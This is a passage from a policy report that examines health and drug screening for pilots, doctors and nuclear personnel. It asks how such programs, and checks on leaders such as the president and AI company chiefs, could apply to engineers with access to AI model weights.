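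*Duty of Notification and Aviation Safety* estimated that unreported health problems played a part in at least 5 percent of fatal accidents in American general aviation, which is mostly small private planes, in 2015. Among airline pilots, concealment appears to be common, but crashes caused by it are extremely rare, partly because airliners have two pilots. Most pilots who hide an illness are more likely to suffer longer than they need to than to cause a crash.

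### Why the rule teaches people to hide

Pilots have to report diagnoses, medicines and visits to doctors on the medical form, so a worried pilot avoids all three. A pilot who sleeps badly and has lost interest in everything has no diagnosis to declare until a doctor diagnoses depression, and can keep the form accurate and the job safe by staying away from doctors. A pilot with the same symptoms who gets help and reports it may be grounded for months, so in practice the rule penalizes treatment.

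This also makes the regulator's data misleading. If a stricter test scares more pilots away from doctors, recorded cases fall and the test appears to work, even though more sick pilots are flying.

Telling pilots where to get help isn't enough. In *Understanding Pilots' Perceptions of Mental Health Issues*, an interview study of American airline pilots, 90 percent felt they understood the resources available, and all had either had a mental health problem or known a pilot who had, but few were willing to talk about the subject. The interviews also suggested that some examiners lead pilots toward the "right" answers to keep them flying. These examiners may think they are being kind, and pilots can choose which examiner to see.

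*Barriers and Facilitators to Mental Health Support Among Airline Pilots*, a 2025 review, cites evidence that pilots are overconfident about their own mental health and much less confident about their colleagues'. Pilots may therefore suspect a problem in a colleague but overlook one in themselves.

### What regulators have changed

Europe acted first. Within days of the crash, its aviation safety agency advised airlines to keep two people in the cockpit at all times, but a year later it let each airline decide. Rules that took effect in February 2021 require airlines to have pilots psychologically assessed before they start flying for the company, and to give them access to a support program. In a typical program, a pilot with a problem talks confidentially to a trained fellow pilot, who can bring in a mental health professional.

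Such programs are popular, but almost nothing is known about their effect. The Mayday Foundation in Germany, which has about 300 volunteers, was already helping 300 to 400 pilots a year before the crash, and Germanwings pilots could use it. Project Wingman, run by American Airlines and its pilots' union, took three to five calls a day. The BEA asked for data on how well these programs work but could not get any, partly because the programs are confidential. In the French survey, done a year and a half after the European rules took effect, more than a quarter of the pilots still said they would hide a problem. Without an earlier survey to compare, we can't say whether that is an improvement. The assessment at hiring would probably have made little difference in Lubitz's case, because he joined Germanwings in 2013, more than four years after his first depression and a year before his second.

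Australia began to let pilots fly on antidepressants in 1987. Researchers there later compared 481 people with aviation medical certificates who had antidepressant prescriptions between 1993 and 2004 with a matched group without prescriptions. The first group had 18 accidents and 113 reported incidents, and the second had 15 accidents and 131 reported incidents. None of the differences was statistically significant, though a study of this size could miss a modest increase in risk. The study covers only pilots who had told the authorities and were under supervision, but a better rule would put more pilots in that group.

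The FAA refused all pilots on antidepressants until 2010, when it began to accept four common ones under a special issuance and gave pilots six months to admit to past treatment without a penalty from the agency. Since July 2026, once the FAA has approved a pilot with anxiety or depression, the pilot's own examiner can renew the certificate unless new symptoms or other concerns appear. The FAA also stopped requiring a report from the chief pilot, in effect the pilot's boss, for most antidepressant cases. In October it added an online tool that shows which medicines pilots may take and how long they must wait before flying (Ryan, 2026, *New FAA Tool Helps Pilots Check Medication Restrictions*).

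A committee the FAA set up to study the problem recommended in 2024, among other things, a way for pilots to disclose mental health conditions without punishment and wider use of peer support. Congress has been slow to follow. The House passed a bill in September 2025, and a year later the Senate unanimously passed its own version, named after John Hauser, a student pilot who killed himself in a training plane in 2021. The Senate bill would give the FAA two years to adopt the committee's applicable recommendations or explain to Congress why not, and would authorize up to $15 million a year to add examiners and shorten the queue. The House still has to approve the Senate's text (Ryan, 2026, *Senate Passes Pilot Mental Health Bill*).

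Interest in the subject revived after an incident in late 2023. Reuters' *US Senate approves legislation to address pilot, air traffic control mental health* (2026) reports that prosecutors charged an off-duty Alaska Airlines pilot with trying to disable a jet's engines in flight. He told police he was having a nervous breakdown.

It is too early to know whether the American changes will work. Repeating Hoffman's survey in a few years would show whether fewer pilots avoid care.

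### Flying again after addiction

Since the 1970s, pilots who depend on alcohol or drugs have been able to return to flying through a program called the Human Intervention Motivation Study (HIMS), which the FAA funds and the main pilots' union administers. Airline managers, fellow pilots and doctors work together to identify pilots with a problem, get them into treatment and arrange their return to work. A specially trained examiner then sponsors each pilot's application for special issuance and monitors the pilot afterwards. The chief pilot must still submit reports in these cases.

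The design gives pilots strong reasons to cooperate. A colleague who reports a friend's drinking is sending the friend toward treatment and probably back to the cockpit, and a pilot who stays sober keeps a well-paid career.

In 2024 the FAA wrote that HIMS had returned thousands of pilots to flying and had an 85 percent success rate. *FAA Accepts HIMS Reform Petition For Review* (Ryan, 2026) repeats the figure without defining success. Success could mean that a pilot finished monitoring, stayed sober for two years, or never had a known relapse, and these definitions would give quite different numbers. It is also unclear whether the figure counts pilots who entered treatment and never returned to flying. The figure has no comparison group, and the FAA, which published it, also funds the program. A National Academies committee that Congress had asked to study such programs reported in 2023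 that it lacked the data to judge how well HIMS works.

Even if the 85 percent success rate is right, about one pilot in seven does not succeed, so the monitoring has to catch relapses before those pilots fly drunk. The pilots who succeed also have unusual advantages, including union support and a salary to return to. Programs for doctors with addictions report similar success and raise similar doubts.

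Some pilots think the program keeps people for too long. In August 2026 a group called Pilots for HIMS Reform petitioned the FAA for defined monitoring periods, objective criteria for reducing them, and independent review of disputed medical decisions. The FAA has agreed to consider the petition but hasn't committed to any changes. The request for independent review follows a case in which a judge found that an airline had used a psychiatric evaluation to retaliate against a pilot who had raised safety concerns. The Transportation Department's inspector general has been auditing the FAA's oversight of HIMS since March, and the audit may produce better data.

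### What would AI staff hide?

Suppose an AI company let people reach its model weights only if they had a clean medical history. Nobody has published a survey of what its engineers would conceal, but pilots' behavior offers some clues. Engineers would probably hide depression and anxiety most often, because they are so common. About one person in ten in the general population reports having had a period of depression. Some engineers would stop seeing a therapist, or pay in cash. Others would hide their use of prescribed stimulants, heavy drinking or recreational drugs. Engineers might not hide exhaustion if their colleagues admire people who stay up all night to save a training run.

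If the same office also looked for spies, people would hide debts and foreign relationships too. Worst of all, someone might hide an approach from a foreign recruiter. Blackmail depends on the victim being too afraid to tell anyone, and an employer who cuts off everyone who reports an approach adds to that fear.

AI companies could make it much easier than airlines can for employees to disclose illness. An engineer who loses permission to export weights for two months can still do nearly everything else, whereas a pilot who can't fly can't do the job. The company could promise, as EDF does, that nobody loses pay. The promise would have to cover unvested shares, because for many engineers those are worth more than their salary.

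Even if a doctor told the manager only that someone should step back, as clinicians in the military program sometimes do, everyone in a group of twenty would notice who had lost access and guess why. Routine rotation would help. If each administrator spent a few weeks of every year without access to the weights, colleagues couldn't infer a problem from an absence, and someone who was struggling could take their turn early.

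Current employees joined without a medical test, and some are hiding an illness now, so a program could open with an amnesty, as the FAA did in 2010. Before the amnesty, an outside researcher could ask staff at several companies Hoffman's questions at the same time, so that no small team's answers stood out, and ask them again a year after screening began. If the share who avoid doctors had risen, the companies should change the program, even if it had found few problems.

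## Do treatment and monitoring programs for doctors work?

American doctors who become addicted to alcohol or drugs can often keep their careers if they accept treatment and about five years of random testing. State physician health programs oversee this, much as HIMS does for pilots, and researchers have followed hundreds of participants for years. Nearly all the evidence concerns addiction. Some hospitals now also test older doctors for cognitive decline, which has led to a federal lawsuit against one of them.

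### How a doctor gets in, and what the contract requires

The programs began in the 1970s as groups of volunteers who helped colleagues with drinking, drugs and mental illness. They now operate in nearly every state under the authority of the licensing board, which can grant or revoke a doctor's right to practice.

Some doctors contact a program themselves, but usually someone else has pushed them. *Five year outcomes in a cohort study of physicians* (McLellan, Skipper and colleagues, 2008) followed 904 doctors with addictions. A licensing board, hospital, insurer or other agency had formally required 55 percent of them to take part. Families, colleagues or employers had pressed the rest, with an implied threat of formal action.

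*How are addicted physicians treated?* (2009), a national survey of program directors, reports that the programs arrange evaluations but don't provide treatment. If the evaluation confirms a problem, the doctor signs a contract that covers treatment and monitoring. In the 2008 study, 78 percent of the doctors began with residential treatment, which lasted 72 days on average, and then attended outpatient sessions for a recommended six to nine months. Doctors who did well could return to work under supervision about six months after starting.

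Testing in these programs is far more intensive than at a nuclear plant, where a worker might face one random test every two years. Doctors phone the program every workday to learn whether they must give a sample. They give samples about four times a month at first and once or twice a month later. A typical test covers 20 substances, and about three-quarters of the time a staff member watches the doctor provide the sample, which makes cheating difficult. Program staff also visit the doctor's workplace unannounced.

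In return, the program makes no further report and nobody takes further action while the doctor keeps to the contract. The board may never learn the name of a doctor who came forward early. A doctor referred by the board can still avoid losing their license.

A single positive test doesn't normally end a doctor's agreement with the program. Almost all the programs responded to a first relapse with a new evaluation, more tests or more treatment, and 42 percent also reported it to the medical board, a hospital or another body. The programs almost always reported a second relapse to the board.

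Board discipline gives a doctor much less reason to cooperate. A board can limit what a doctor does, restrict prescribing, suspend or revoke the license, and list the doctor in a national databank. These powers protect patients from a doctor the board already knows about. But a doctor who expects only punishment will hide the problem, as many pilots do, and a colleague may keep quiet to avoid ending a friend's career. McLellan and colleagues warn that a purely punitive system could leave more addicted doctors undetected, though they have no data to test this.

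### What happened to 904 doctors

The study covered every doctor with a diagnosed addiction who entered one of 16 programs between September 1995 and September 2001. It traced their outcomes over five years using program records and laboratory results. Alcohol was the main problem for half the doctors, and opioids for just over a third.

During the study, 102 doctors moved out of their program's state, and the researchers had no later records for them. The published percentages leave these doctors out, but the table includes them.

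| Status five years after the contract began | Doctors | Share of all 904 |
|---|---|---|
| Licensed and working | 631 | 70% |
| License revoked | 87 | 10% |
| Died | 30 | 3% |
| Retired or left practice voluntarily | 28 | 3% |
| Unknown | 26 | 3% |
| Moved away, no later records | 102 | 11% |

The published success rate of 79 percent covered only the 802 doctors who stayed, and it counted 42 who worked outside patient care as successes. Counting everyone who moved as a failure would lower the rate to 70 percent. The true rate is probably closer to 79 percent, since 78 of the doctors who moved had transferred to another state's program, generally in good standing. The other 24 left without telling anyone, and the researchers suspected that they were trying to avoid monitoring.

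The relapse figures also need careful reading. Among the 647 doctors who completed their contracts or had them extended, 126 tested positive at least once, in an average of 94 tests over 56 months, and only 33 of those tested positive again. The other 81 percent of the 647 never tested positive. Later reviews often repeat that figure, but it excludes the 155 doctors who failed to finish, 48 of whom lost their licenses after a serious relapse. Counting those 48 lowers the relapse-free share to about 75 percent. *Setting the Standard for Recovery*, another article about the same doctors, gives 78 percent.

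### Would they have recovered anyway?

In the general population, 40 to 60 percent of people relapse within six months of finishing addiction treatment, so the doctors did very well by comparison. But they were unusual patients, with long training, good incomes and careers worth protecting, and most had weeks of residential care. The study had no comparison group of similar doctors who went without monitoring, so we can't tell how much of the success came from the treatment, the tests or the fear of losing a license. An AI company would need to know this because it can pay for treatment and tests but has no license to revoke.

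A trial that left some addicted doctors unmonitored would be hard to defend, but programs could randomly assign doctors to three or five years of monitoring and compare relapse rates. The results would also help settle whether HIMS monitors people for too long, as some pilots complain.

The researchers surveyed 42 programs and used the 16 with suitable computer records, which they acknowledge may have been among the best funded or best led. Each program's own records staff collected the data under the researchers' supervision, and one researcher, Gregory Skipper, worked at Alabama's program. Laboratory results are hard to distort, so these ties to the programs probably matter less than the missing comparison group. Lawson, a physician at Georgetown University Law Center, says articles about the programs tend to paint an "overly rosy picture".

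Other studies report similar results. *Characteristics and outcomes of doctors in a substance dependence monitoring programme* (Brewster, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2008) followed 100 doctors in Ontario. Seventy-one had no known relapse, and another 14 relapsed but completed the program. The success rate is therefore 71 or 85 percent, depending on whether those 14 count as successes. *Treating Alcoholism As a Chronic Disease* reports that about a quarter of the doctors in Washington State's program relapsed.

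*A systematic review of the efficacy, effectiveness and cost-effectiveness of workplace-based interventions* is the broadest recent summary. It draws on an earlier review of 19 studies of programs for health workers, in which 80 to 90 percent of participants returned to practice or stayed in it. Abstinence rates among doctors ranged from 56 to 86 percent. Different definitions and lengths of follow-up must explain some of that range, but real differences between programs may also contribute.

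These studies mainly measure whether doctors stay sober and employed, rather than whether their patients are safe. McLellan and colleagues found 159 incidents of alcohol or drug use among the 647 doctors. Ten happened while the doctor was on duty or on call, and the records include one case of harm to a patient, from over-prescribing. That is encouraging, but the records include only harm that someone noticed and wrote down, so they could miss, for example, a surgeon who was slow and shaky the morning after drinking.

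The programs may also protect patients by removing doctors who don't recover. Most of the doctors who failed did so during treatment, before they returned to work. In a dangerous job, removing people who don't recover may be as valuable as helping others recover.

Twenty-two doctors died while in the programs, six of them by suicide. Addiction raises the risk of suicide, and without a comparison group we can't know whether pressure from the programs added to it.

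### When the program is wrong

In *Do programs to help doctors with substance abuse treat them fairly?*, Harvard psychiatrist Boyd (2016) describes how six years as an associate director of the Massachusetts program left him with doubts about standard practice. According to Harvard Medical School, he and his colleague John Knight argued in a review that such programs have too little oversight and no clear standards.

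Critics call the programs coercive because a doctor who disputes an evaluation or refuses treatment risks a report to the board. *Letter to the Editor* (2016), published in the American Medical Association's ethics journal, gives the usual reply that the programs are voluntary and any compulsion comes from boards and workplaces. The programs also give doctors an alternative to suspension.

That reply is right about who can take away a license. But a program shares in that power if its report may lead to a doctor losing their license, and all 904 doctors in the main study joined under some pressure. Pressure may even be part of why the programs work. The important question is therefore whether a doctor can get a mistake corrected.

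North Carolina's Office of the State Auditor investigated the state's program for doctors after several doctors alleged that it had intimidated people into treatment they didn't need. Its report, *North Carolina Physicians Health Program* (2014), covers ten years and about 1,140 doctors. Outside experts read 110 randomly chosen case files and found enough evidence in every one to justify sending the doctor to a treatment center.

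The experts found no bad referrals in the 110 files, which is reassuring, but there could still have been as many as about 30 in the full 1,140. They were also reading files that the program itself had compiled.

The appeals process was much worse. A doctor who disagreed with an assessment had to complain in writing to the medical director and the clinical director, who may have made the assessment themselves. These two then presented the complaint to a committee and, as members of it, helped decide the case. The doctor could not attend or see the file. Members of the licensing board also sat on the committee, so the board could have learned the names of doctors who had been promised confidentiality.

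The program also had financial conflicts of interest. It sent doctors to about 19 centers that both evaluated and treated people. An evaluation could cost about $4,500 and a 12-week course of treatment about $46,000, so a center could earn ten times as much if it found a doctor ill. In 2012, 11 of 82 doctors were treated at the center that had evaluated them. The centers also gave about $13,700 towards the program's 2012 staff retreat. That was less than 1 percent of the program's revenue, but it gave doctors reason to wonder why the program chose those centers. The program listed only out-of-state centers until the auditors raised the matter.

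The auditors found no abuse, but they concluded that it could have happened unnoticed. The board removed its members from the committee and promised to evaluate the program twice a year. A follow-up audit by the North Carolina Office of the State Auditor found that the program had taken appropriate corrective action. Other states can't assume that their programs have made the same corrections, since North Carolina's weaknesses were discovered only because doctors complained and an outside official had the power to open the files.

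Programs can also be too lenient. McLellan and colleagues mention one that closed after allegations of poor monitoring.

The Justice Department found that Indiana's nursing board violated the Americans with Disabilities Act by barring nurses who took medicine for opioid addiction from the state's monitoring program. In a settlement, the board agreed to let nurses stay on their medicine. The case didn't involve doctors, but such medicine was also rare in the doctors' programs. Opioids were the main problem for more than a third of the doctors in the 2008 study, yet only one of them received methadone, a standard treatment.

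The dispute continues. In August 2026 the Association of American Physicians and Surgeons, a doctors' advocacy group, used *Physician Health Programs Need Reform* to publicize an article that compares the programs to prison.

### Testing older doctors' minds

Doctors usually enter addiction programs only after someone notices a problem. Cognitive decline can go unnoticed for years, especially by the person it affects, so some hospitals test all doctors above a set age, typically 70. In KFF Health News' *When the Doctor Needs a Checkup*, one researcher guesses that as many as 200 of the more than 6,000 U.S. hospitals have such a policy.

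Under a policy adopted in 2016, Yale New Haven Hospital in Connecticut requires doctors and other clinicians aged 70 or over to take eye and neuropsychological tests when they apply to renew their right to treat patients there, and every two years after that. *Cognitive testing of older clinicians prior to recredentialing* (Cooney and Balcezak, 2020) reported that 18 of the first 141 people tested, or 12.7 percent, had deficits that could impair their work. According to The Hospitalist, six of them retired and 12 agreed to practice only under close supervision. Balcezak was the hospital's chief medical officer, so he was reporting on his own institution's policy.

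These people were working clinicians who had asked to continue, which suggests that ordinary supervision had missed or tolerated a good deal of impairment. But the number of people a hospital flags depends on its threshold. Hartford HealthCare, also in Connecticut, found some cognitive impairment in 14.4 percent of the 160 older practitioners it tested. The University of Virginia's health system has tested about 200 since 2011, and the results significantly changed the work of only four. Finding out which hospital has the better threshold would require comparing patient outcomes.

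In February 2020 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces federal employment discrimination law, sued Yale New Haven Hospital for age and disability discrimination. The hospital told Orthopedics This Week (2020) that the challenged policy protects patients, treats doctors fairly and follows similar standards in other industries.

The EEOC's lawyers argued that the hospital had admitted it could not show the tests made patients safer, and that this admission defeated its defense against the disability claim (Bloomberg Law's *Yale Lacks Proof Testing Older Doctors Aided Safety, EEOC Says* (2022)). The judge didn't accept that the admission settled the matter and refused to let the agency seek an early ruling on it.

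The court cleared the case to proceed to trial on October 23, 2026 (Colvin, 2026, *Yale New Haven Hospital can’t ditch lawsuit over age-biased physician test*). The judge had turned down requests from both sides to decide it without a trial. Both sides agree that age is the strongest single indicator of cognitive decline and that the decline can be hard to detect. They disagree about whether the tests are vital to patient safety and whether the policy covers too many people, according to *EEOC Lawsuit Against Yale for Age Discrimination Will Proceed* (Employment Practices Solutions, 2026). The hospital says that assessing older doctors case by case would be impossible or highly impractical.

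Hartford HealthCare and a children's hospital in Texas have paused or closed their programs because of the lawsuit, and few hospitals have started new ones. Yale New Haven continued testing during the case. State licensing boards could take over the testing, since the age discrimination law covers employers but not boards, according to *A rationale and framework for addressing physician cognitive impairment*.

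The tests may also judge doctors against the wrong standard. Del Bene, Howard and colleagues (2025) tested 190 healthy doctors aged 35 to 65 for *A model for the cognitive assessment of physicians*. On average, the doctors scored half to one standard deviation above typical 45-year-olds, and even those in their early sixties outscored that group. A doctor who starts well above average can therefore lose a lot of ability and still score as normal. Correcting the scores for age hides even more of the decline, because it lowers the standard as the doctor gets older.

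The researchers would rather assess doctors after a worrying error than test everyone past a certain age. Doctors who did poorly would pause their practice, and those who did well would go on to simulated cases and observation at work. This approach avoids flagging many healthy people, but a doctor may not be assessed until a patient has been harmed. Peer reporting could give an earlier warning, though Thomas Gallagher, a physician at the University of Washington, told KFF Health News that it doesn't work well because doctors hesitate to report one another.

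### What AI companies could copy

The most useful part of the doctors' system is confidential treatment backed by monitoring. An AI company could pay an outside body to evaluate engineers, arrange treatment and run the monitoring tests. An engineer who kept to the monitoring contract would keep the job, and the company would learn only that the engineer should not have access to the model weights for a while. It would learn more only if the engineer broke the contract. Colleagues worried about a friend's drinking could call the outside body instead of the company's leak investigators.

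To avoid North Carolina's mistakes, such a program should not let the people who evaluate an engineer also sell the treatment, or let managers and security investigators sit on the committee that hears appeals. Engineers should be able to read their file and speak to the committee.

The cost looks manageable. In the 2000s, the average doctors' program spent about $521,000 a year on 65 to 75 participants, or roughly $7,500 each, not counting treatment. Most states covered this by adding about $23 to every doctor's license fee. About 10 to 12 percent of American doctors develop an addiction at some point. If AI staff are similar, about two in a group of twenty administrators would develop one during their careers, so it would make more sense for several companies to share a program than for each to run its own.

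The license would be harder to replace. Doctors put up with years of phone calls and urine tests because refusing could end their careers, and 24 of the 904 still left. An AI engineer could move to a rival. A company does have some leverage because it controls the engineer's job, access to the weights and unvested shares. Threatening to take the shares might work almost as well as threatening a license, but the company would then save money whenever somebody failed the program. The auditors criticized a similar conflict of interest in treatment centers that profited from their own diagnoses.

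Tests can confirm that an engineer has stayed sober, but not that one has recovered from depression or mania. Almost a third of the doctors in the 2008 study took antidepressants for depression or anxiety as well as being treated for addiction, so people in a program would often have both problems. The outcome studies support a monitored return to work for people with addictions, but the support is much weaker for people with other illnesses.

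Testing everyone over 70 would make little difference at companies where most engineers are decades younger. But if a company ever uses cognitive tests, it should compare its staff with people who do similar work, because an exhausted or ill engineer who is much slower than usual might still easily outscore the general public.

When a doctor breaks the contract, the program has to report it to a state board whose job is to protect patients. At an AI company, the report would go to an employer that might badly want the engineer back on the training run.

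## Can screening reach the person at the top?

Reliability programs usually don't cover the person who makes the final decision. Everyone who handles an American nuclear weapon needs certification, but the president, who can order its use, does not. The heads of AI companies aren't screened either, and some of them hold the votes needed to remove them. British banking is the best working exception, because regulators must approve a bank's chief executive before the appointment takes effect.

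### The president and the major

The nuclear reliability program covers some senior military officers. Under the Department of Defense manual, the head of Strategic Command personally certifies some of the generals and admirals who would fly aboard the airborne launch post. But the senior officials who review certification decisions don't need certification themselves unless their other duties require it, and the manual covers nobody outside the department.

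The president is exempt but has more power than anyone the program covers. According to the Congressional Research Service, the president alone can order the use of nuclear weapons, and neither the generals nor Congress can overrule the order. If missiles were on their way, the president might have less than ten minutes to decide. William Perry, a former defense secretary, told Radiolab's *Nukes* (2017) that a president could go ahead even if everyone in the room objected.

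In 1973 Harold Hering, an Air Force major who had rescued downed pilots in Vietnam, was training to be a missile launch officer. He did not object to the checks on launch crews, but nobody had described any check on the president. According to Bunk's *What if the President Ordering a Nuclear Attack isn't Sane?*, he asked his instructor after class how he could know that a launch order "came from a sane president". The instructor told him to put the question in writing.

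By Hering's account, the Air Force pulled him out of training about six days before graduation. His superiors told him he had no need to know. He appealed, and the Air Force withheld his promotion, took away his security clearance and permanently disqualified him from its reliability program. After he exhausted his appeals, it made him retire. He became a truck driver and later an addiction counselor.

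The Air Force saw the case differently. General Russell Dougherty, who ran Strategic Air Command, wrote that Hering kept saying he would turn the keys and then adding conditions, such as whether he thought the order was legal. Hering told Radiolab that this was false and that he had only wanted to hear that some check existed. Dougherty's worry was serious, since deterrence depends on an enemy believing that crews will obey. But if "reliable" means willing to carry out any authentic order, better screening makes the president's judgment matter more, because it removes the people most likely to hesitate.

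Hering had reason to ask his question. During the Watergate investigation, Richard Nixon was drinking heavily and told visitors that he could leave the room and have tens of millions of people dead within half an hour. Slate's *An Unsung Hero of the Nuclear Age* (2011) repeats reports that Nixon's defense secretary, James Schlesinger, told commanders to check with him before acting on any unusual order from the president. Schlesinger had no legal authority to do this. If the reports are right, the only check on Nixon was one Schlesinger had improvised in secret.

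Wellerstein (2017), in *The President and the Bomb, Part III*, worries less about a raving president than about a rational one who gives a rash order under pressure. He thinks the standards for weapons crews would suit the people at the top too, but recognizes that it would be hard to choose someone to apply them. Presidents have shown restraint so far. CSIS's *A Sobering Duty*, a study of how each president has handled authority over nuclear weapons, found that most were horrified when they first saw the plans for nuclear war. This is reassuring about past presidents, but fewer than twenty people have held the office since 1945, which is a small sample.

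### What the 25th Amendment can't do

The Constitution has a procedure for a president who can't do the job. Under Section 4 of the 25th Amendment, the vice president and a majority of the 15 heads of executive departments can declare the president "unable to discharge the powers and duties of his office", and the vice president takes over at once. If the president objects and they stand by their declaration, two-thirds of each house of Congress must agree within 21 days, or the president gets the powers back. This requires a larger majority than impeachment, which needs only a simple majority in the House.

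Nobody has ever used Section 4 of the Twenty-Fifth Amendment. The Congressional Research Service's *The Twenty-Fifth Amendment* (2024) calls the vice president "the indispensable actor" because the other officials cannot invoke Section 4 without one. Nearly all of these officials owe their jobs to the president, who can dismiss department heads. Congress could replace the department heads with a separate review body, perhaps including doctors, but it never has, and a president could veto the bill.

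The amendment also has a narrow purpose. It doesn't define "unable", but the Congressional Research Service's *The Twenty-Fifth Amendment and Presidential Inability, Part 7* (2024) cites a commentator's view that its framers did not mean to cover incompetence or poor judgment. Just Security's *How the Twenty-Fifth Amendment Applies Today* (2026) takes a somewhat broader view, arguing that officials may infer a medical problem from a pattern of erratic decisions if they consult medical experts, and that severe alcohol or drug abuse could count. On either reading, the procedure is meant for impairment and would not normally cover a healthy president who makes a reckless decision.

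Section 3, which lets presidents hand over power voluntarily, has worked better. George W. Bush used it twice and Joe Biden once, each time for a medical procedure under anesthesia. An AI company could easily copy it by naming in advance who decides about training runs while the chief executive is ill, exhausted or in treatment. Routine use would make handing over power less embarrassing when the problem is serious.

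Some members of Congress would rather limit a president's power to launch nuclear weapons than assess the president's reliability. A bill reintroduced in 2025 would require a declaration of war from Congress before a president could launch a nuclear first strike. The requirement would apply equally to any president, and one of the bill's sponsors, Ted Lieu, told Radiolab that he had expected it to apply to Hillary Clinton.

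Some reasons to exempt a president from screening don't apply to the head of an AI company. Voters choose the president, and a medical panel that could overrule them would hold enormous power, but nobody outside an AI company elects its chief executive. Deterrence may also require one person who can decide in minutes, while a training run that lasts for months can wait a week for a second opinion.

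### Elon Musk's drug tests

Elon Musk has run SpaceX for more than twenty years, and Fortune (2026) reported in February that the company had bought xAI, his AI developer. For years, news organizations have published allegations about his drug use, relying largely on unnamed sources. He denies the main allegations.

In January 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Musk had used LSD, cocaine, ecstasy and psychedelic mushrooms, often at private parties, and that his drug use had worried executives and directors at his companies. *Tesla, SpaceX leaders concerned over Elon Musk's drug use* (Trudell, 2024) reports Musk's written reply that he agreed to three years of random tests at NASA's request after he smoked marijuana on a podcast in 2018, and that the tests found no trace of drugs or alcohol. It also reports his lawyer's statement that SpaceX still tested him at random and that he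 had never failed a test.

The *New York Times* went further in May 2025, reporting that Musk had used drugs more heavily during the 2024 election campaign than previously known, according to Clough's (2025) *Musk's drug use on campaign trail stoked concerns, NYT says*. The newspaper also claimed that he had advance warning of drug tests at SpaceX, which matters more for screening, according to Mediaite's *Elon Musk Took Ketamine Daily, Sometimes Mixing It With Other Drugs*. Musk said the *Times* was lying and that he had tried prescription ketamine a few years earlier but had not taken it since (Dawn, 2025). He then posted a negative urine test for ketamine, cocaine, amphetamines, opiates and cannabis, from a sample collected on June 11, according to IBTimes UK's *'I Am NOT Taking Drugs'* (2025).

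The public can't settle the dispute from these results. Urine tests detect most of these drugs for only a few days, so a single test on a known date is weak evidence about the month before. Random tests are much better evidence if they really are unannounced. The standard federal panel leaves out ketamine, LSD and psychedelic mushrooms, and Musk's post did not list the drugs his three years of tests covered. His clean results could therefore be genuine whether or not the newspapers are right. Drug tests also can't show whether someone's judgment is impaired, or whether a lawful prescription is affecting their work.

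Better testing would help Musk if his account is accurate. Years of clean results would be hard to dismiss if an outside laboratory chose the dates, published the list of drugs it tested for and reported to someone he did not employ. Under the current arrangement, an executive could offer the same defense whether or not it was true.

Fitness for duty also covers more than drug use. *Elon Musk isn't the first CEO to use drugs on the job* (Beltran, 2024) reports that the *Journal* suggested drugs might have affected Musk's behavior at a 2017 SpaceX staff meeting, and that he later blamed lack of sleep. At a nuclear plant, a supervisor would have to act whether the cause was drugs or lack of sleep.

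### What his directors could do

Beltran writes that members of Tesla's board expressed concern in 2018 about Musk's use of recreational drugs and Ambien, a sleeping pill. The *Journal* reported that Linda Johnson Rice left the board in 2019 partly because of her concerns about drugs. It also alleged that Musk had taken drugs with a SpaceX director at least once. If so, that director would be a poor judge of the matter. Musk's lawyer said that the article contained "false facts" but did not specify them.

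Charles Elson, a corporate governance specialist, told *Fortune* that a Tesla factory worker who openly used illegal drugs on shift would almost certainly lose the job. He expected the boards to do nothing about Musk because they were "fearful of being accused of interfering with a genius". Another expert, William Klepper, said that SpaceX had to comply with the Drug-Free Workplace Act, which he wrongly said requires testing. The act requires federal contractors to have a drug policy and an awareness program, but not to test anyone.

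By Musk's account, NASA asked for random drug tests after he smoked marijuana on camera. NASA could insist because it was a customer and SpaceX needed its contracts. A board is much less able to insist when the company's share value depends on the chief executive, even if it has the legal power. Tesla's directors have that power, since Musk holds no special voting shares there.

At SpaceX the directors don't even have the power to remove Elon Musk, who is chief executive, chief technology officer and chairman. Only holders of class B shares can remove him from the board or as chief executive or chairman, according to the filing quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *Only Elon Musk Can Fire Elon Musk From SpaceX, Filing Shows*. SpaceX gave these shares, which carry ten votes each, to insiders when it prepared to sell shares to the public in 2026, and Musk holds most of them. Estimates of his share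 of all votes range from 79 percent in Fortune (2026) to more than 82 percent in Digital Journal's *All in on Musk, SpaceX's self-declared 'dream weaver'* (2026) and 85 percent in Axios' *Musk declares himself CEO for life* (2026).

SpaceX's directors could still ask Musk to take a test, record his refusal, or resign and say why. But a director who pressed too hard could lose the seat at the next election, which Musk's votes would decide. Any rule that makes a test compulsory for a controlling owner has to come from someone whose permission or money the company needs.

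### OpenAI's five days in November

OpenAI's board had the power to remove its chief executive, and on November 17, 2023, it dismissed Sam Altman. The board said he had not been "consistently candid" with it but gave no examples. Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, unless the board resigned and reinstated him. Many of them also stood to lose money, because the company had been arranging a sale of employee shares. By November 22, OpenAI had agreed to take Altman back, and most of the directors who had fired him were leaving.

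Helen Toner, one of those directors, later said that Altman had withheld information and had given the board inaccurate accounts of the company's safety processes. She also said the board learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter. The new chairman, Bret Taylor, replied that an outside review had found that concerns about product safety did not prompt the dismissal. According to OpenAI's summary of the review, the law firm WilmerHale interviewed dozens of people and concluded that the old board had acted within its discretion, that trust had broken down, and that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". Altman rejoined the board in March 2024. OpenAI has not published the full review, so outsiders cannot use it to judge between the two accounts.

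The directors' mistake was partly procedural. They may have had good reasons to distrust Altman, but they had no written standard that he had failed, no independent finding, and no successor whom the staff would accept. All they could do was dismiss him. A nuclear commander with doubts about an officer can suspend them for three months while a doctor or investigator looks into it. OpenAI's board could have taken a similar step, such as requiring two directors to approve a training run while an outside lawyer examined a specific complaint. Employees would have found it harder to organize a revolt against a temporary measure with stated reasons.

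The episode also showed that staff and investors can overturn a board's decision without a vote. If they opposed a decision based on a failed drug test, the board would have stronger evidence, but it would have to reveal private medical information to use that evidence in public.

### Who can remove the head of each lab

The law now gives a different answer at each leading American company.

| Company | Who can remove its head | Main obstacle |
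|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The company's board, whose members the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation appoints and can replace | When this structure began in October 2025, nearly the same people sat on both boards, including Altman |
| Anthropic | The board. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members hold no stake in the company, was set up to choose most of the directors | No public test of whether the directors would act against a founder |
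| Google DeepMind | The chief executive and board of Alphabet, Google's parent | Alphabet's two founders together hold a majority of the votes |
| Meta | The board on paper, and Mark Zuckerberg in practice | Zuckerberg is chairman and chief executive, and holds about 60 percent of the votes |
| SpaceX, which owns xAI | Holders of class B shares | Musk holds most of those shares |

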